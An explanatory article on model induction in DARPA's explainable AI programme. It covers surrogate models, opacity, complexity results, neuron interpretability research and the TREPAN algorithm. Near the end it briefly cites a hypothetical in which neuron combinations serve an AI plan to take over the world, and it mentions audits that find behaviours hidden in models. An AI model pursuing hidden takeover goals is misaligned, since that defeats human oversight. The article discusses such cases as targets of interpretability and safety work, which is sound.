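# Model induction in DARPA's explainable AI programme: explaining black-box systems by approximation

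## What DARPA meant by model induction

Model induction is a way of explaining a machine-learning system by experimenting on it. An investigator sends the finished system many inputs, records the outputs, and uses these records to build a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way and that a person can read. The name comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2016 call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. Craven and Shavlik were already extracting decision trees from neural networks in 1996.

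A model, in this setting, is a function that takes in a description of something (a loan application, a photograph) and returns an answer (a credit decision, the word "truck"). A learning algorithm produces the function from examples with known answers, instead of a person writing it by hand. The algorithm starts from a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the formula's answers mostly match the known ones. The result is the trained model. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe this with notation in which a learner takes *n* records and their *n* known answers and returns a predictor *b*, which turns any new record *x* into a predicted answer *b*(*x*).

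A person can read the parameters of a small model. A linear model of credit risk might have one weight for income and another for missed payments, and the sign and size of each weight show how that factor changes the predicted risk. A neural network passes its input through many layers, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Molnar (2025) writes in *Methods Overview* that a human has no chance of following the exact path from input to prediction.

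Such a network is a black box because the people who need an explanation can observe its outputs but cannot see or understand how it arrives at them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives two reasons for this opacity. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. DARPA was mainly worried about complexity, which disclosure would do little to resolve. A court order could reveal a secret scoring formula, but someone who received every parameter of a large neural network would be about as puzzled as before.

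### Why DARPA wanted explanations

DARPA saw the difficulty of explaining AI systems as a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned logically with symbols that people could more or less read, so a record of the steps could be the basis for an explanation. Those systems were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Systems that learned from data worked much better but left no such readable record.

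Intelligence analysts were already using algorithms that sift large volumes of video and other data and recommend items to them. An analyst must decide which items deserve more work and which to report as evidence. The algorithms often raise false alarms, and their performance can drift as the data change, so the analyst has to catch both problems. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), David Gunning, who ran the programme, described an analyst who had to put her own name on any recommendation she passed on and would be blamed if it was wrong.

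DARPA's other intended users were the people who test and operate autonomous vehicles. They must decide which missions to give a machine, often in conditions its designers did not plan for. Gunning said in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that when an unmanned vehicle comes back from a mission, the operator will want a debrief on why it succeeded, failed or turned around. This was still mostly a future need. Gunning told TechTalks that autonomous systems trained by deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, were not quite in the field yet.

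Neither group builds machine-learning systems, and Gunning's programme was deliberately aimed at such lay users. DARPA wanted them to understand individual decisions, know a system's strengths and weaknesses, and have some idea of what it would do next. An approximate model could help users a good deal in predicting a system's behaviour, even if it misrepresented how the system worked internally.

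### The three strategies

DARPA published the call on 10 August 2016. It gave three example strategies, and applicants could combine them or propose something else.

- **Deep explanation** means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it yields something a person can use. One suggestion was to borrow from image captioning and train a second network to write the explanations. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of progress slides, gives a sample of such output: a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown.
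- **Interpretable models** means training a different sort of model, one whose form people can read. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which are compact lists of if-then rules that researchers had used to predict strokes.
- **Model induction** leaves the trained system as it is and studies it from outside. DARPA's example was LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour around one input.

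DARPA defined model induction as experimenting with "any given machine learning model" as a black box in order "to infer an approximate, explainable model". Experimenting means that researchers choose the inputs, or queries, instead of waiting for records to turn up. Because the method must work on "any given" model, it cannot depend on how the original was built, which is why DARPA expected it to suit almost any machine-learning application. The inferred model is only approximate, so it will sometimes disagree with the original. Elsewhere in the call, DARPA described such models as inferred "solely for the purpose of explanation", so the original system goes on making the decisions.

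Researchers now usually call the simpler model a surrogate. A global surrogate covers all the inputs the black box might receive, and a local one covers only those near a particular input. Researchers usually judge both by their fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues calculate like accuracy, but with the black box's answers in place of the true ones. A surrogate's fidelity can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a black box sorts 100 cases into two classes and gets 90 right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. The surrogate's fidelity is 95 per cent, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on how many of the five cases where they disagree the black box got right.

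In the AFCEA article, which dates from the programme's first phase, Gunning described a model that could explain what is generally happening inside the black box, but acknowledged that it might not be the exact algorithm in there. He also described training a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) alongside a complex system and using the tree to explain what the network was doing. Such a tree is a surrogate if it is fitted to the network's outputs, but an interpretable model in its own right if it is fitted to the original data.

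The call has one more sentence on model induction, which people who cite the definition often forget. In it, DARPA hoped for richer techniques that would use abduction (inference from observations to whatever would best account for them), reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The quotation marks around "rationalize" are DARPA's own and suggest some unease about the word. This goal differs from fitting a surrogate, which can be scored by comparing its outputs with the black box's. A story can be plausible to its audience and still have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, and whether such a rationalization explains anything is disputed.

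DARPA's wording loosened over the years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha kept the definition but left out the sentence about rationalizing. They also changed the call's phrase "as a black box" to "such as a black box". This may be only an editing slip, but it makes a black box one example of a model to experiment with, where the call had said to treat any model as one. By July 2021, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation by Turek, the programme's later manager, had dropped the black box from the definition altogether.

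### "Post hoc", "model-agnostic" and "black-box"

Writers on model induction often use "model-agnostic", "post-hoc" and "black box" as if they were interchangeable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, combine all three when they write that to be model-agnostic is to "extract post-hoc explanations by treating the original model as a black box". All three terms apply to their method, LIME, but they don't always apply together to other methods.

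*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) defines a post hoc explanation method as a separate procedure applied to an already-trained model, and warns that the resulting explanation may not reflect the model's internal reasoning. *ReasonX* (2026) distinguishes model-agnostic methods, which do not use knowledge of the model's internals, from those that do. Finding the images that make a particular neuron respond most strongly is therefore post hoc but not model-agnostic, because the method is specific to neural networks.

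"Black-box" is more ambiguous, because it can describe either the model or how an investigator treats it. In permutation feature importance, an analyst shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the predictions get. This treats the model as a black box, but it also works on a linear regression whose weights are visible. The technique is post hoc and model-agnostic too, but it is not model induction as DARPA defined it, because it ranks the inputs and doesn't produce a model that imitates the original.

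Gunning himself used the term less strictly. He told TechTalks that RISE, a method from Boston University, was an example of model induction. RISE varies an input image, records how the output changes and draws a heat map of the regions that mattered to the decision. This is experimenting on a black box, but the heat map is hard to call an approximate model because it can't be run on a new image to get a prediction.

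### The programme and its teams

The programme ran from May 2017 to May 2021. In his slides for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected eight to twelve developer teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million per year. DARPA ended up with eleven, each of which had to build both an explainable model and an interface that presented its explanations to users. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to measure whether an explanation helps. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The teams chose their own test problems for the first 18 months and were to be compared on common ones for the remaining 30. User studies ran throughout.

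The table lists Gunning and Aha's label for each team's explainable model. "Analytics" means picking out events of interest in images, video, text and other data, and "autonomy" means explaining the decisions of a simulated autonomous system.

| Lead organisation | DARPA's label | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Deep learning | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal model induction | Both |
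| University of California, Los Angeles | Pattern theory+ | Both |
| Oregon State University | Adaptive programs | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Cognitive modeling | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Explainable reinforcement learning | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Deep learning | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Deep learning | Analytics |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic | Analytics |
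| Texas A&M University | Mimic learning | Analytics |
| Rutgers University | Model induction | Analytics |

Only two labels contain the words "model induction", and neither team's work fits the term exactly. Gunning told TechTalks that Charles River Analytics treated a system as a black box, ran millions of simulated examples through it and expressed what the team inferred as a probabilistic program, which is easier to interpret. In his November 2017 slides, he described the same team as experimenting on the learned model "as a grey box". The second description fits the work better, because the team also probed the network's internal representations to find out how it encoded concepts that a user would recognise.

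Rutgers's approach is labelled simply "model induction", but it fits the definition less closely. Its method, Bayesian teaching, selects the small set of training examples that best conveys what a model has inferred. In an example from the Gunning slides, a system classifies a face as angry, and the explanation consists of faces that resemble it and faces that do not. If this produces a simpler model of the system, that model forms in the user's mind.

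Texas A&M's mimic learning is the closest of the three to a surrogate, although DARPA gave it another label. A deep model makes the predictions, and a shallow, more readable model provides the explanations. Some related work had labels that did not suggest model induction. Examples are the Berkeley team's RISE and the part of the Carnegie Mellon project that tried to explain existing black-box agents from live observation or from logs of their actions. The labels are therefore a poor guide to how much of the programme was model induction.

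### The assumed trade-off with accuracy

All three strategies responded to the call's assumption that there is "an inherent tension" between how accurately a model predicts and how well people can explain it. Deep learning often performed best but was the least explainable, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning plotted families of techniques by accuracy and explainability in a chart for applicants, and marked the explainability axis "notional".

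Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She argued that the trade-off is often a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well once the data has been properly prepared. In her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The significant gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and processing it again. This evidence comes from one project, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but DARPA had offered no stronger evidence for the trade-off. By 2019 Gunning and Aha had softened their wording from "there is" a tension to "there seems to be" one.

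The programme's own results were evidence against this assumption. Turek reported on Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique that checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same sort of evidence it relied on in training, and corrects the prediction if it is not. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on bird photographs, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. In a 2021 retrospective on the programme, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues wrote that they had expected a tension between explainability and performance, but had found evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what to learn, but allowed that this may not hold in every case.

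Little of this evidence bears directly on model induction. Guided Zoom feeds an explanation back into the classifier's decision, and the argument in the retrospective is about training. A surrogate is fitted after training and doesn't change the black box's decisions, so the black box stays exactly as accurate as it was. The drawback is that the two models can disagree, and whether that is acceptable depends on the task. Where Rudin is right, a readable model would predict just as well and there is no need to approximate anything. Ribeiro and colleagues chose harder tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, where the vocabulary is too large for any short set of rules to cover. Nobody can read the accurate model for such a task, so approximating it is at least worth trying.

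## Why inspecting a complex model directly does not explain it

When the weights of a model are available, approximating it makes sense only if people cannot get the explanation they need by looking inside. DARPA's call took this more or less for granted. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Having every parameter of a model is not the same as understanding what the model does.
2. A person can follow only a short computation from start to finish.
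3. The parts of a trained network need not match any concepts that people have.
4. Therefore, inspecting a complex model does not by itself explain it.

The second premise would not be enough without the third, because people can understand long computations when they can group the steps into meaningful parts. A programmer can understand a web browser well enough without following every operation, because its developers wrote it in pieces with names and purposes. A trained network has no such labels, and if its parts also match nothing a person would recognise, there is no obvious way to group them. This third premise was close to the standard view until recently, but research in 2025 and 2026 has weakened it more than the others.

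### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes opacity that comes from secrecy, from lack of skill and from complexity. Rudin's two reasons cover secrecy and complexity. Access to a network's weights removes only the opacity that comes from secrecy. An expert witness could help a judge who cannot read code, but a complex model remains opaque even to a skilled engineer with full access.

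The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, gave a more general definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Whether a large network is essentially opaque to humans therefore depends on which elements are relevant. It is if every weight matters to the explanation, but it may not be if a hundred neurons are enough to account for a particular decision.

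Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with 100,000 weights, one for each word in a vocabulary, is decomposable but has too many weights for anyone to simulate by hand.

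In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person might know about a program: the algorithm it carries out as a whole (functional transparency), how the code implements that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened in a particular run (run transparency). An engineer who logs every intermediate number a neural network computes for one input has a great deal of run transparency, but may still have no idea what algorithm the network is following.

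### Reading a billion numbers

A person cannot simulate a large network by hand. Reading a billion parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years. Reading Qwen3-32B, an open language model with roughly 32 billion parameters, would take about a thousand years. The reader would still not know how the parameters interact. Checking every pair in the billion-parameter model at the same pace would take about 16 billion years, and a prediction depends on far more than two parameters at a time.

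A weight also has no fixed effect that a reader could record. In a common type of network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. When the total is well below zero, a small change to one of the weights does not change the neuron's output, however large that weight is. A weight that is irrelevant for one input to the network can be decisive for another.

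Reading all the numbers in a model does not explain its behaviour, even though a computer can read a billion of them in seconds. Anthropic's 2023 piece *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that the company's researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behaviour they saw. It compares their problem with that of neuroscientists, who must work out how firing neurons produce thoughts and decisions.

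### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Many neuroscientists hoped that more complete data would let them understand the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip. Engineers completely understand its design, so the two could check their answers. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record the state of every transistor at every moment, which is more complete data than anyone has on a brain.

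Jonas and Kording then applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage, and found that some were essential to one game but not to the other two. Each transistor in the chip does some small job, such as helping to add two digits, that has nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip contained a Donkey Kong transistor. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though no transistor had the job of representing brightness.

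Other analyses did find real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but none recovered the organisation an engineer would describe, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and circuitry that decodes instructions. The study tested methods common in neuroscience at the time, and better ones might have recovered more. The chip also differs from a trained network because people designed it. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that understanding every part is enough, because each part of this chip was a transistor, which is a simple switch.

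### How hard the explanatory questions are

The first premise also has a mathematical version. Complexity theory studies how the time a computer needs grows with the size of a problem, so it can show whether a question about a model is hard even for a machine that has every weight. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies it to questions about why a model gave a particular answer for an input. Each model *M* in the paper takes *n* yes-or-no features, written as a string *x* of zeros and ones, and returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

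Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady income, a home and no missed payments. An applicant with a steady income and a home gets the loan despite a missed payment.

- **Minimum change required.** Is there an input *y* that differs from *x* in at most *k* features and gets a different answer? For this applicant *k* = 1 is enough, since losing the home would lose the loan.
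- **Check a sufficient reason.** Do certain features of *x* settle the answer whatever values the others take? Income and home together do, but income alone does not.
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most *k* features that settles the answer? Here the smallest has two.
- **Count completions.** If some features are fixed and the rest can vary, how many of the resulting inputs does the model approve? With a steady income fixed, it approves three out of four.

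A model with three binary features has eight possible inputs, few enough to try them all. With 100 features there are more than a million trillion trillion, so a computer needs a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues studied which kinds of model allow one, comparing perceptrons (linear models with a cut-off), neural networks, and a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
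|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which theorists treat as feasible. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still. All these differences in difficulty depend on standard but unproved conjectures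 such as P ≠ NP.

The smallest change that flips a perceptron's answer is easy to find because each feature pushes the answer one way by a fixed amount. A computer ranks the features by how strongly they support the current answer, then flips them in that order until the answer changes. Neural networks can't be ranked this way because they can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) acts as a NOT gate, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A unit that computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) acts as an AND gate, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A fast, general method for counting a network's completions could therefore be used to count the solutions of any logical formula, and theorists doubt that such a method exists.

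Depth probably adds to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues proved, under a further unproved assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6 for networks whose weights have few digits.

These results give model induction some theoretical support, because three of the four questions would be easy to compute for a decision tree fitted to a network. The answers would describe the tree, though, and would hold for the network only where the two agreed. Even readable models can be hard to explain. The table shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for a single decision tree, and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports more cases in which some kinds of explanation take a prohibitive amount of computation for models with fully visible logic. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that voting groups of decision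 trees are harder to explain than single trees on all four questions. Wider questions are not always harder, since *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) reports that, for neural networks and decision trees, the smallest set of features that suffices across all inputs is easier to find than the smallest set for one input.

These results concern the worst case, and the networks that people train may be easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues also do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A computer could quickly find the smallest input change that alters the output of a perceptron with 100,000 weights, but a user might still not understand the perceptron.

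Researchers who study network internals face the same obstacle. Many of them look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for the smallest circuit as intractable, citing work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, and says that researchers have therefore turned to approximations. These approximations can be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that one widely used method produces markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

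### The evidence that neurons are readable

In 2023 the third premise seemed well supported. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A common example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, and studied those models instead.

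Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped establish this view, but his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that it is mostly wrong. He says the famous neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron grows offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

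An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata now finds a single main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 per cent figure. The increase is still very large, though some of it may come from a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata accepts that the exact share depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how far into the weak activations one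 looks.

Nanda's objection is serious, because a sufficiently abstract description can fit almost any set of examples after the fact. A description that predicts what a neuron will do next is harder to write. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, but the descriptions also passed harder tests. When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73 per cent of the damage that could be reversed. They could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10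 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

Other groups have found much the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of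 when this neuron fires did not mention "John", so someone who read only that description would have missed the neuron's function.

The third premise is still true of what could happen in a network, but it now looks wrong as a description of most neurons in current language models. In Lipton's terms, these models are much more decomposable than researchers thought in 2023.

### What readable neurons leave out

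Switching off most of a language model's neuron activations does not make the model simple enough for a person to simulate. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in one model's specialised blocks of neurons, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on lost performance to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. At one neuron description a second, a person would need more than three days to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model.

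The person would then have a very long list of parts, which the microprocessor study shows can be of little use. "Contributes the name John" is a more informative description than "is a switch", but much of what a network does depends on how its neurons combine. In Nanda's example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could serve a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and neither neuron's description would hint at this. A small average loss also gives little reassurance, because the behaviour that matters most to a safety tester may be rare and may depend on the weak activations that the researchers switched off.

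Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is even harder to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind one specific token, and that summarising what lies behind a behaviour spanning many tokens remains difficult. The review adds that an analysis may find one real cause of a behaviour and miss others that work alongside it.

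Cammarata responds to some of this by arguing that each neuron researchers explain makes its neighbours easier to understand, because it limits what they could be doing, and that AI agents can run the necessary experiments on an enormous scale. He also suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, though he labels that idea highly speculative. Readable neurons are already useful for narrower purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the job. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

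None of this explains a recommendation to the intelligence analyst DARPA had in mind, who must decide whether to take responsibility for it. She needs a short account of why the system picked this item and when it is likely to be wrong. To write that account, a person or another AI system has to choose which of the several hundred thousand active neurons to mention and how to describe their joint effect. The account will omit most of the computation, so it too will be an approximation, although one made with knowledge of the model's internals.

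## Approximating a whole model with a simpler one

To build a global surrogate, investigators ignore the neurons altogether and work only from the model's inputs and outputs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a query distribution, the rule for picking inputs. Investigators might reuse the records the black box learned from, draw each feature at random, or build a statistical model of realistic inputs and sample from that.
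2. Run each input through the black box and record the output. The true answers play no part.
3. Choose a class of readable models, such as decision trees with at most eight leaves (the endpoints, where a tree gives its answer).
4. Search that class for a model that reproduces the recorded outputs.
5. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs, because a surrogate can match the old ones by memorising them.
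6. Read the result.

*ReasonX* fits a three-level tree to a neural network in a few lines of Python. The code is the same as for ordinary tree training, except that the network's predicted labels replace the original ones. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) makes the same substitution to explain a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, then turns the tree into one formula per class. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a series of conditions, and the formula for a class joins all the paths that end in that class with "or".

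Decision trees are a common choice for the third step. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) uses them mainly because they resemble the model being explained, a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It also discusses selecting the forest's most representative tree instead of fitting a new one.

### The objective

The search in step 4 is a minimisation problem. Let *b* be the black box, *G* the class of readable models, *g* a candidate from that class, and *D* the query distribution. Investigators want the *g* that minimises

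Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *b*(*x*)] + λ · Ω(*g*), where *x* is drawn from *D*.

The first term is the probability that the surrogate and the black box disagree on a random query, which is one minus the fidelity. Ω(*g*) measures complexity, for example by counting leaves, and λ is the penalty per unit of complexity. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it raises fidelity by more than one percentage point. When the outputs are numbers rather than classes, the average squared difference usually replaces the first term.

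Many methods cap the simpler model's complexity instead of penalising it. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a model whose error on some region of inputs is close to the lowest its class can achieve, and whose complexity is below a set threshold. Other methods add terms to the objective. For example, BETA, described in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2018), learns a set of rules and also penalises overlap between them, since a reader may not know which of two overlapping rules applies.

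Algorithms rarely find the true minimum. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that building an optimal decision tree is NP-complete, so most practical methods are greedy and add whichever test looks best at each step. Exact methods are becoming more practical. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that leading solvers for one broad family of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

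### A worked example

The lender in the earlier example asks for any two of a steady income, a home and no missed payments. Suppose investigators don't know this rule and query all eight combinations equally often.

A tree with one test, "steady income?", agrees with the lender on six of the eight applicants, so its fidelity is 75 per cent. It is wrong about the one who has only an income and the one who has everything except an income. Adding a second level that tests for a home doesn't help. The tree is then right about people who have both an income and a home and people who have neither, but the decision for everyone else depends on missed payments, which it doesn't test, so it is right about only half of them. No two-level tree does better than 75 per cent. An exact tree needs a third level and six leaves, but a lopsided tree with four leaves, exact only for people without an income,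 reaches 87.5 per cent.

If complexity means the number of leaves, the exact tree minimises the objective when λ is below 1/16. Between 1/16 and 1/4, the tree with one test minimises it. Above 1/4, the best tree is a single leaf that gives everyone the same answer. The data don't determine which of these is the right explanation, because λ reflects how much complexity the reader will accept.

The query distribution matters just as much. If 90 per cent of applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, the lender approves 97.2 per cent of them. A surrogate that approves everybody then has a fidelity of 97.2 per cent, even though it tests none of the conditions.

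In this example, an algorithm that chose tests only by fidelity would stop after one test, because the second level does not improve fidelity. Most tree-growing algorithms therefore choose tests that reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed the answers at a leaf are. The second level reduces impurity by making two of the four leaves unanimous.

The exact tree needs six leaves, even though the rule can be stated in one line. It would need only two if a single test could check whether an applicant meets at least two of the three conditions.

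### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that uses tests of this kind. An *m*-of-*n* test lists *n* conditions and passes if at least *m* of them hold. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and repeatedly tries to add another, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. For the lender, it could go from "income" to "income and home" and then to "at least two of income, home and no missed payments", and this last test would be exact.

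Many earlier methods for extracting rules worked only on certain kinds of network or required special training. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle, querying it for outputs, so it could also be run on other opaque models.

The oracle also removes a weakness of ordinary tree learning, in which every test divides the data and the tests near the bottom of a tree rest on very few examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets covered 303 heart patients, and four levels of even splits would leave fewer than 20 of them in each branch. At a node below "over 50" and "high cholesterol", TREPAN generates imaginary patients who satisfy both conditions and has the network classify them, until it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing the next test. It draws each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data, so a patient's combination of age and blood pressure may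 be unrealistic even though each value is realistic on its own.

Most tree algorithms of the time finished one branch before starting another. TREPAN instead expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree goes wrong at that node. A node with a reach of 40 per cent and a fidelity of 90 per cent scores 0.04. One with a reach of 10 per cent and a fidelity of 50 per cent scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The order matters because Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests. TREPAN also stops splitting a node once it is 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the inputs there get the same answer.

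They tried the algorithm on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. All figures in the table are percentages on held-out cases. C4.5, a standard algorithm, built the "ordinary tree" from the original data.

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
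|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were probably more accurate because the network could label as many cases as TREPAN required. They were also smaller. For protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests and C4.5's had 155. A fairer count includes every condition inside an *m*-of-*n* test, which gives 36 for TREPAN and 155 for C4.5.

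These are good results, but the networks were tiny by current standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) later applied TREPAN to a network that predicted exchange rates, one that controlled elevators, and groups of networks.

### Sampling where the tree needs data

Sampling each feature separately discards information about which values occur together in the training data. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) kept some of this information in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* by modelling the data as overlapping clusters and sampling from those.

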